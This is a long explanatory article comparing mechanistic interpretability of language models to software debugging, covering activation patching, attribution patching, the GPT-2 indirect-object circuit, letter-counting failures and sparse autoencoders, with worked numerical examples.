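# Interpretability tools as debuggers: tracing a model's decisions to neurons and features

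## What a debugger does, and what a neural network offers instead

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, take in text and calculate which piece of text is likely to come next. When such a model gives a false answer, or carries out a request it should have refused, the output alone does not show what went wrong, so researchers look inside the network for the parts responsible.

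Many interpretability researchers compare their work to debugging, the process of finding and removing faults in software. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, lists debugging as an opportunity for researchers to trace unexpected behaviour to specific internal mechanisms, then fix or retrain the model. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, hopes for "surgical edits" in its essay *on optimism for interpretability*. It also promises customers "the precision of written software" in an advertisement, its product page *Understand and debug your AI model*. Whether this confidence is justified depends on how closely a network resembles a program and what debugging a program requires.

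### Debugging an ordinary program

In *How Failures Come to be*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller works through a failure in a small program that sorts the numbers a user types after its name. Given 9 8 7, it correctly prints 7 8 9, but given 11 14, it prints 0 11, although the user never typed a 0.

The programmer starts from the wrong output. The 0 came from the first cell of an array, the row of memory cells that holds the numbers, and the sorting routine was the last code to write to that cell. So the programmer adds a line that prints the array and its size when the routine starts. It prints 11, 14 and 0, and a size of 3, but the array has room for only two numbers. The main program had passed argc as the size, which counts the program's own name along with the numbers; it should have passed argc − 1. The routine therefore sorted one cell too many and moved a 0 that happened to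 lie next to the array in memory to the front. After this correction, the program prints 11 14.

Zeller separates three stages. A *defect* is an error in the code. When the defective code runs, it creates an *infection*, an error in the program's state, which can spread until it causes a *failure*, an error visible from outside. Debugging follows this chain backwards. A defect does not always cause a failure. The run on 9 8 7 contained the same mistake, but the stray cell did no harm. Testing can therefore show the presence of errors but never their absence, a remark Zeller takes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

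The slides also sketch a way to find the cause by comparing a run that works with a run that fails. The programmer copies part of one run's state into the other and checks whether the resulting run fails. Repeating this with smaller and smaller differences narrows the cause down to single variables. Interpretability researchers do much the same with neural networks and call it activation patching.

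In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller calls a theory about a failure's cause a "diagnosis" only if it explains the earlier observations and predicts new ones, for instance that the failure will disappear after the fix.

Ubuntu's manual page for GDB, a standard debugger, lists four main functions: starting a program under chosen conditions, stopping it at a chosen point, examining what has happened, and changing things to experiment with a correction. Other debuggers can also replay a run exactly. The rr project, which makes one of them, describes debugging as tracing effects to their causes, which is much easier if the tool can run the program backwards. rr does this by restoring an earlier checkpoint and running forward to the desired moment. Robert O'Callahan, rr's author, told Communications of the ACM in an interview that if the processor is deterministic and the tool has recorded every input,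 the processor will do the same thing again.

Each step of the procedure takes something for granted.

| Step | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- |
| Reproduce the failure | The same input leads to the same run |
| Stop the program and read its variables | Memory divides into separate variables with known names and types |
| Follow the bad value backwards | Each value comes from a few places, and the source code shows which |
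| Patch the defect | Some line differs from what the programmer intended, and changing it leaves the rest alone |
| Rerun the tests | Someone can state what the program ought to do |

Even in software, a debugger can show names and source lines only if the compiler has recorded them. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes. According to GNU's manual for GDB, programmers should request debugging information from the compiler. This information records each variable's type and which source line corresponds to which machine address. Without it, the programmer sees only unlabeled numbers and their addresses.

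### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in a form that suits tracing.

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. This list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers alternate with MLP (feed-forward) layers.

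An attention layer consists of *attention heads*, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones. A head extracts some information from the residual stream x_j at each position j, v_j = W_V x_j, and mixes it according to an attention pattern A, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where A_ij is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. It then adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i. A determines where the information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and how it writes the result. Researchers can study the attention pattern and these matrices separately.

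An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of *neurons*, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron computes one number, its *activation*, from the stream, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

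The final residual stream is therefore a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all neurons

The logits depend linearly on this sum, apart from a rescaling step before the end. A researcher can therefore split the score of any candidate token into one direct contribution per head and per neuron. The split leaves out indirect effects, where one component changes what a later one does, and researchers are often looking for those effects.

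Engineers write the code for a language model's architecture and training procedure, but they don't choose its weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model predicts text well, and further training shapes how it answers users. As a result, no programmer writes a line of code that makes the model refuse a request or get a date wrong.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the program that builds its prompts, calls its tools and feeds back the results. The harness is ordinary code, so developers can debug it in the literal sense. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents an interactive debugger for software-writing agents, with breakpoints, stepwise execution and live editing of prompts and tool calls. Connecting it to each of three existing agents required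 editing 39 to 42 lines of code. A developer can use it to find the step where an agent went wrong, but explaining why the model chose that step requires examining the network's internals, which breakpoints on prompts don't expose.

### Weights as a binary, activations as memory

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022), an informal note by one of the founders of the field, gives the fullest comparison between neural networks and programs. It likens interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled binary without the source code, rather than working on a familiar program. The network's weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the program's memory while it runs, and a neuron, or more generally a direction in activation space, to a variable.

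Olah argues that nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs and outputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length. The same is true of programs, but reverse engineers can still understand them because the code is a finite description of what happens on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, and although they may run to hundreds of billions of numbers, operating systems are large too.

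A description such as y = x + 5 is useless, though, to someone who does not know what x and y are. Likewise, each weight describes how one activation affects another, but a researcher learns nothing from it without knowing what the two activations represent. The reverse engineer must first divide memory into variables, then work out what they mean. Olah concludes that finding the network's equivalent of variables is arguably the field's central task. Modularity, the division of a system into separate working parts, matters less in Olah's view. Olah argues that a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying".

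Programs tend to keep one thing in one byte because processors operate on bytes. Olah sees a similar pressure in neural networks. A neuron applies a nonlinear function only to its own activation, which encourages training to line up one concept with one neuron. The residual stream has no such pressure. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single entry of the residual stream is therefore a poor candidate for a variable compared with a single neuron.

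But many neurons fail the test because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons.

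The analogy depends most on networks having something like a program's variables, and this is also its least supported part. A reverse engineer knows that the binary once had variables because a person declared them. A network never had source code to recover, and Olah states as an assumption that its activations can be broken into independent, understandable pieces. If that is true, the analogy gives good reason to expect patient work to succeed, though Olah warns that the work will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. Otherwise, some of what a model does may be impossible to describe in terms of named variables.

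### What is easier in a network, and what is harder

In some respects a neural network is ideal for debugging. Anyone who has the weights can record every intermediate value of a run. Runs are easy to replay because the computation depends only on the weights and the input tokens. The main source of variation is the random choice of each output token, which a researcher can fix or record, though small rounding differences between machines remain. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so a backward trace reaches the input after a known number of steps. The researcher can also overwrite any activation mid-run and let the later layers continue from the altered value. Unlike most debuggers, interpretability tools can use one backward computation to get the gradient, an estimate of how much a small change in each intermediate value would change the output.

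Researchers can easily observe every activation, weight and gradient in a neural network, while neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) draw this contrast in *Visualizing Weights*, a study of an image-recognition network, but write that "the challenge lies in determining what those values represent". They compare synthetic images that show what excites a neuron to automatic variable names in a program. These names become less reliable as neurons become more complex.

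The second difficulty, after missing names, is that causes spread over many parts. The stray 0 in Zeller's program came from one cell, which the program read because of one wrong argument. In a transformer, every value that a layer reads is a sum of contributions from everything before it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, and the outputs of all these neurons pass through that stream to an equally large number of later neurons. They also found hints that some heads and neurons erase what others have written. A backward trace therefore branches at every step, and the researcher has to choose which branches to drop.

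Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that in many published results, altering an internal feature changes several behaviours at once, changes the target behaviour on one input but not on a similar one, or has the same effect as other alterations. They write that "the debugging analogy collapses" under these conditions, because the supposed component no longer behaves like a stable part.

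Their example shows how a neuron can be mislabeled even when the measurement is sound. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine *el doctor*, and a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might stand for "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or for "male", in which case it merely expresses gender. All the training examples fit both readings, so telling them apart requires sentences that break the pattern, about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not.

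The same example shows that a language model lacks a specification. *El doctor* is a valid translation, so it would pass any test of the output. Whether the model has a fault depends on how it arrived at the word and whether its developers object to that route. The sorting program's purpose could be stated in one sentence. A language model's training objective, "predict the next token", is precise but doesn't describe what anyone wants from the model, and developers' written rules for its behaviour leave many cases to judgment. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before tracing one in a network.

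Engineers can give a network named variables from the start by building a concept bottleneck model, which is trained to compute a set of expert-labelled concepts and base its output on them. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which experts corrected the intermediate concepts of such a model for grading knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and its performance improved significantly. However, experts must supply the concepts in advance, the concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks, and no comparable list exists for everything a general language model does.

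### Usefulness to engineers as the standard

By 2022 the field had many methods and little agreement on how to judge them. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and called the research "largely unproductive". Their main complaint was that researchers mistook hypotheses for conclusions. For example, a researcher might decide that a picture of what excites a neuron looks like a dog, then report the neuron as a dog detector. They also objected that papers featured their best cases, often on toy models, and rarely tested methods on randomly chosen neurons or tasks.

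One proposal is to judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers "diagnose and debug models". By this standard, a plausible description of a neuron is the weakest kind of evidence. A description that yields a correct prediction is better. Better still is a result that lets someone do something useful, such as constructing an input that makes the model fail or editing the model with a predictable effect. The proposed benchmark, based on an earlier suggestion, has one team plant a flaw in a network and scores a method by how well it helps other people find it. Planting the flaw provides a known right answer, which real networks lack, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

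Researchers have since built many such test models and applied the tools to networks far larger than those in the survey. But in 2026 Lee and colleagues still judged that many interpretations fall short of a debugging claim that an experiment could prove wrong.

### Three jobs under one name

"Debugging" covers three different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Explaining a known failure most closely resembles the first thing Zeller's programmer did. The researcher has an input and a bad output, and looks for the components that led from one to the other. A good explanation has to meet Zeller's standard for a diagnosis and predict what will happen when the researcher alters those components.

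Once the bug in the sorting example was explained, repairing it took a change of a few characters. In a network, a repair can be made without an explanation, and developers routinely train away a bad behaviour without knowing its cause. Even when a researcher finds the cause, it may also serve many harmless purposes, so that removing it damages the model. Judging a repair therefore requires checking the original failure, related inputs that nobody used in making the repair, and everything the model could do before.

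Ordinary tests are worst at finding unknown failures, for Dijkstra's reason. Lee and colleagues recall language models that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers then showed that the models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, because they had learned shortcuts from quirks in the data. In Zeller's terms this was a defect without a failure, like the run on 9 8 7, and researchers found it by experimenting with the inputs. Räuker and colleagues think interpretability could reveal such faults where test sets cannot, but they add that a method that relies on a dataset can only characterise the model on that data. Unknown faults are also harder to start looking for. A known failure comes with an input to rerun and an output to trace back from, whereas someone looking for unknown faults has to search the whole network with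 no wrong answer to start from.

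## Pinning down the failure and finding the parts that cause it

Users describe failures in general terms, saying that a model can't count letters, for example, or is wrong about where someone lives. To trace such a failure, a researcher first needs a test case made up of a prompt on which the model fails, a nearly identical prompt on which it succeeds, and one number that measures how the two outputs differ. The two prompts should differ as little as possible. They form a *contrast pair* and serve the same purpose as the failing and working runs that Zeller compares.

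### From a complaint to a test case

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested letter counting with prompts that stop just before the count, such as "The number of a's in apple is", so the whole answer is one token. They gave 10,000 of these prompts, split equally among correct answers of 1, 2 and 3, to small open models from 2024. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

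They then made contrast pairs by changing the word (*apple* to *ada*), the letter (*a* to *p*), or both. The choice of what to change matters because a contrast pair can only reveal components that respond to the difference between its prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian locates the components that track the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the components that select which fact to recall.

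The number to explain is usually a *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. It has a simple meaning in terms of probability:

P(right) / P(wrong) = e^(logit difference)

A logit difference of 2 means the right answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the wrong one, whatever the other tokens' logits are. Datta and colleagues subtract the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers from the right answer's logit.

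Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because components add to the residual stream, so each one changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even less useful here because it misses any contribution too small to change the top answer. The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises even when a change only lowers the wrong answer's logit. A researcher should therefore check the two logits separately as well.

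An invented example, numbers included, makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a model completes "Ann left Oslo for Rome. She now lives in" with "Oslo", but answers "Rome" if "quit" replaces "left". Let D be Rome's logit minus Oslo's. D is −1 on the failing prompt and +3 on the working one, so the gap to explain is 4. The researcher suspects one neuron, whose activation at the last token is 4 in the failing run and 1 in the working run.

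### Direct contributions to a logit

The cheapest method needs no intervention, since a single run gives every component's direct contribution to the logits. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts that models recall, gives the formula for a neuron:

contribution to a token's logit = m (v · e)

Here m is the neuron's activation, v is its output vector, and e is the token's vector in the matrix that produces the logits. The dot product v · e measures how well the two vectors match.

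In the invented example, the match is 0.1 for Rome and 0.6 for Oslo. At an activation of 4, the neuron adds 0.4 to Rome's logit and 2.4 to Oslo's, so it contributes −2 to D. In the working run it contributes −0.5. Its direct contribution therefore accounts for 1.5 of the gap of 4.

The formula leaves out the rescaling step before the logits, a simplification that researchers still make. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), for example, ignores this step when it splits the first token of a response into contributions from each head, and then splits each head's contribution by the prompt positions the head attended to.

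A more serious problem is that many components act mainly through later ones. For example, a head may write information that determines where a later head attends. The first head still has some direct effect on the logits, but this is a side effect, and translating it into tokens misrepresents what the head does. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) argues that many studies still make this mistake and justify their readings only by how plausible they look. Later components can also erase what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) points out that the two contributions then largely cancel, so an earlier component can appear to push strongly for a token even though little of its output remains at the end.

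### Ablation

Ablation includes these indirect effects because the researcher replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value and lets the later layers recompute. This takes one extra run for each component tested.

The simplest replacement is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a neuron or head having its usual average output. Mean ablation instead uses the average over a reference set of texts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the set must be chosen carefully. Wang and colleagues were studying sentences in which one name appears twice, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. Otherwise the average would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated. Resample ablation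 uses the component's activation on another input, so the replacement is at least a value that the component really produces.

In the invented example, the choice changes the size of the effect considerably:

| Replacement for the neuron's activation | Value | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the failing run) | 4 | −1.0 |
| Resampled from another text | 3 | −0.3 |
| Mean over many texts | 2 | +0.5 |
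| Zero | 0 | +2.0 |

All three ablations show that the neuron pushes the model towards Oslo, but the effect ranges from 0.7 to 3. None of them shows whether the neuron has anything to do with the word "left". Heimersheim and Nanda note that an ablation changes the output if the activation matters for any part of the task, such as recognizing that the text is in English or that the answer is a place.

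### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching uses the contrast pair to control for everything the two prompts share. Researchers usually call the run with the desired behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted", even when the failing prompt is ordinary text.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
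3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value and let the later layers recompute.
4. Calculate how much of the gap the patch closed.
5. Repeat for each component and token position of interest.

The formula for step 4 is:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, 1 means it restored D to its clean value, and a negative value means it moved D further from that value. In the invented example, setting the neuron to its clean value of 1 raises D from −1 to 1.4, so the recovery is (1.4 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.6. Of the 2.4-point increase, 1.5 points come from the neuron's direct contribution and 0.9 from its effect on later components.

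A component can matter even when patching it leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, is therefore too quick to conclude from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which a third component responds only when two earlier ones both carry the right signal, so restoring either one alone in the corrupted run does nothing. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one reveals both, because damaging either breaks the behaviour. If either of the two components is enough by itself, restoring one works, but damaging one has no effect. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

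A search usually starts with the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moves to single heads and MLP layers, then to neurons. *Path patching* changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other effects alone. This can show whether a component affects the output directly or through a particular later head.

### Estimating every patch at once

Each exact patch takes a run of the model, and there may be a great many patches to try. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The gradient offers a shortcut called attribution patching:

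estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of D

With the gradient taken in the corrupted run, two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once.

Suppose the gradient for the invented neuron is −0.6. The estimate is then (1 − 4) × (−0.6) = 1.8, a recovery of 0.45, whereas the exact patch gave 2.4, a recovery of 0.6. The estimate is too low because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. With the neuron at 4, a later head already gives Oslo nearly all its attention. That attention hardly changes when the neuron is reduced slightly, but it does change when the neuron is reduced to 1.

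Kramár and colleagues found this kind of error in real models, along with another that occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. They propose corrections for both and recommend checking the highest-scoring components with exact patches. Those checks remove false alarms but don't find important components that were ranked too low by the gradient estimate, so the researchers also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate what they might have missed.

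The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported only a weak match between estimated and exact effects for connections between components (R² = 0.27). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects when the task was to pick the right name in a sentence, and 42% to 69% when the task was to recall facts. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, because the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

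Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to a change. Their correction added a term for the curvature of that response and raised the misplaced head to 12th. But for factual recall, even a five-step version that needs more computation left errors of 32% to 64%, so a gradient ranking of the parts behind a factual mistake is only a shortlist. Zhang and Wang tested only single-token changes, so the figures may not hold for longer ones.

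A few components often account for most of the error in attribution patching. In one GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of it. The paper's method measures some components exactly and uses the errors it finds there to adjust the other estimates. On single prompts, this reduced the error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computation on exact patches of the top-ranked components. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, it reduced the error by 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected estimates.

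### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The best-known result of this kind of tracing comes from a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with Mary, the indirect object. The researchers generated similar sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

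They worked backwards from the logits using path patching, replacing activations with ones from sentences about three unrelated people. Three heads in the later layers contributed most directly to the right answer. These "name mover" heads attend mainly to Mary and copy the name they attend to. They then looked for what directs the name movers' attention and found four earlier heads that steer it away from John. Those four depend on heads that detect that John has already appeared. The circuit finds all the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the name that is left.

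The complete circuit has 26 heads. Two of them consistently make the right answer less likely, possibly because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes during training. Eight are backups that take over the copying when the name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so that ablation alone would greatly understate the importance of the name movers, which matter most in the circuit.

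The explanation covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers while building the circuit, although removing every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task. They also could not explain why the four steering heads attend where they do. Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit left 87% of the logit difference, but a high score does not prove that a circuit is complete.

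The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model rules out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is the sort of practical test Räuker and colleagues wanted, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

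In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched one head at a time, using prompts with swapped names and measuring the logit difference, and detected only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the heads had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

Later work suggests that the circuit varies more between prompts than the original account implied. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the circuit for each prompt from a single run by identifying which earlier outputs made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2, the circuit depends heavily on which name comes first. In Pythia, another small model, it changes with minor differences in wording. A circuit averaged over many templates can therefore combine several mechanisms, and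 someone debugging one failing prompt may need the circuit for that prompt.

The choice of metric also affects what counts as a failure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such prompts right, well below 99.3%. The gap probably arises because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. The model can give Mary a higher logit than John and still give a third word a higher logit than either, an error that the logit difference between the names doesn't detect.

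### What patching found in letter counting

GPT-2 usually succeeds at the indirect-object task, so its circuit for that task explains a success rather than a failure. Letter counting is a real failure, and patching gave a much less tidy result there.

Datta and colleagues first trained probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from activations) to read the correct count from the residual stream. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model then answered wrongly. Their accuracy fell at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The residual stream contained the correct count, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

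Activation patching found no attention head that specialises in carrying the count to the end of the prompt, only small recoveries, mostly below 5%, across many layers. Most of the evidence about the wrong answers came from the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into token probabilities partway through the network. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last layer's attention heads shifted about 9% of the probability away from the correct count, and its MLP layer shifted another 8%. In the Llama model of the same size, almost all of the shift came from the last MLP layer.

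Datta and colleagues conclude that late layers suppress an answer the model has already computed. Their patching experiments only partly support this, because they kept only pairs in which the model leaned towards the right count on the clean prompt, whereas they applied the logit lens to prompts the model got wrong. They also didn't test a repair, which would have checked more directly whether the late layers cause the mistakes.

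### Contrasts that change two things

In the sentence about Mary and John, changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer from Mary, the first name in the sentence, to John, the second. A head that responds to this change might track either the name or its position. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest swapping the first two names as well, so that the right answer changes to John but is still the first name. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by building sentences that reversed one while preserving the other. Both signals affected where the name movers attended, but position mattered more.

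The invented pair about Ann has the same weakness. "Quit" is rarer than "left" and often refers to a job, so the suspect neuron might respond to either property rather than to a misunderstanding about moving house. More pairs with different verbs would help tell these explanations apart.

Narrow contrasts also hide whatever the prompts share. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with the same phrase about Joe Biden will find components that distinguish the two people but miss those that determine that the answer should be a country. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow contrasts for finding candidate components and a wide range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit.

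### Interventions that create unnatural states

An intervention can also make the network behave in ways it never would on real text. Some early patching experiments produced the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak effect of the MLP layers two to five times as high. In the indirect-object task, it made one attention head look harmful, although that head normally helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms, and they recommend swapping words instead.

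Using real prompts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A patched run combines one activation from the first prompt with everything else from the second, and that combination may not occur with any real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. Such activations can trigger pathways that are normally dormant, and the output may then appear to confirm a wrong explanation.

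How often this happens in practice is still disputed. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies the problem by adding to a pretrained model hidden pathways that have no effect on ordinary test prompts. Because the researchers know where these pathways are, they can tell which interventions give misleading results and measure how well different warning signs detect those results.

### Behaviour with no deciding token

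All these methods work best when the failure comes down to one token, but many serious failures can't be reduced that way. A chatbot may become more flattering over a long conversation, or a coding agent may spend thousands of tokens on a plan before it deletes the wrong file. In these cases, no single pair of logits represents the difference between good and bad behaviour.

One option is to measure the first token where the two behaviours differ. If a refusal would begin with "Sorry" and compliance with "Sure", the difference between their logits is a usable measure. This fails when both responses open with the same words, or when the model starts to comply and then refuses.

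Another approach is to score the whole response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of a complete response with its average probability when other plausible tokens replace one token of the prompt. A large difference marks that token as important. This method finds influential words in the prompt rather than components inside the model, though a researcher could also use the probability of a full response as the measure for patching. But a model can express the same decision in many ways, so over thousands of tokens, the score may depend more on phrasing than on the decision.

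Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest measuring something inside the model, such as the activation of an important neuron or the output of a probe. This gives a single number even when the behaviour is diffuse, but the trace then explains that number, and the researcher has to show separately that what it measures drives the behaviour. For long agent transcripts, it is often more practical to rerun the model from different points, find the step that made the bad outcome likely, and build a contrast pair for that step.

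## Reading activations through learned features

Patching can show that a neuron helps cause a wrong answer without showing what the neuron represents. Researchers can look for a pattern in the texts that activate the neuron strongly, but often those texts have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text. A researcher who traced a wrong answer to such a neuron would have found a cause but not a diagnosis in Zeller's sense, because nobody could predict what the neuron would do on the next prompt.

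Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons one at a time. They now train a second network to express the model's activations in terms of features, each meant to stand for one concept.

### More concepts than neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition, the suspected cause of polysemantic neurons, in networks small enough to draw. One network had to compress five input values of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the inputs were usually active together, the trained network stored only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

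Rarity matters because the stored values interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart. Suppose one input is 1 and the others are 0. Reading along a neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even though the neighbour's input is 0. Reading along either of the two far directions gives cos 144°, about −0.81. The network applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and so removes the −0.81. A small negative offset before the ReLU removes the 0.31 as well. If two inputs are active together, the stray readings add up, and some stay positive even after the offset. This seldom happens when inputs are rare, so it adds less error overall than leaving three inputs out.

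A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so large models have much more room than the toy networks. Experiments on the toy networks do not establish how much real language models rely on this, which is still disputed in 2026.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons activate at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers explain why using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses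 between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, and so favours the neuron that responds to both contexts. The researchers therefore left the model unchanged and tried to separate the concepts after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is trained on activations recorded from the language model, usually from one layer. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature activations z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

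z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. This term penalises descriptions that use many features, on the assumption that any piece of text involves only a few of the concepts a model represents.

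A tiny invented case shows the effect. Suppose x has two entries, the offsets are zero, and the dictionary has three features: "place" with direction (1, 0), "departure" with (0, 1), and "moving house" with (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) then has two exact descriptions:

| Description of (3, 4) | Error | Penalty at λ = 0.2 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × place + 4 × departure | 0 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
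| 5 × moving house | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4.9 × moving house | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The penalty favours one feature over two, as intended. But it also favours 4.9 over the correct 5, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the added error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoid this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK.

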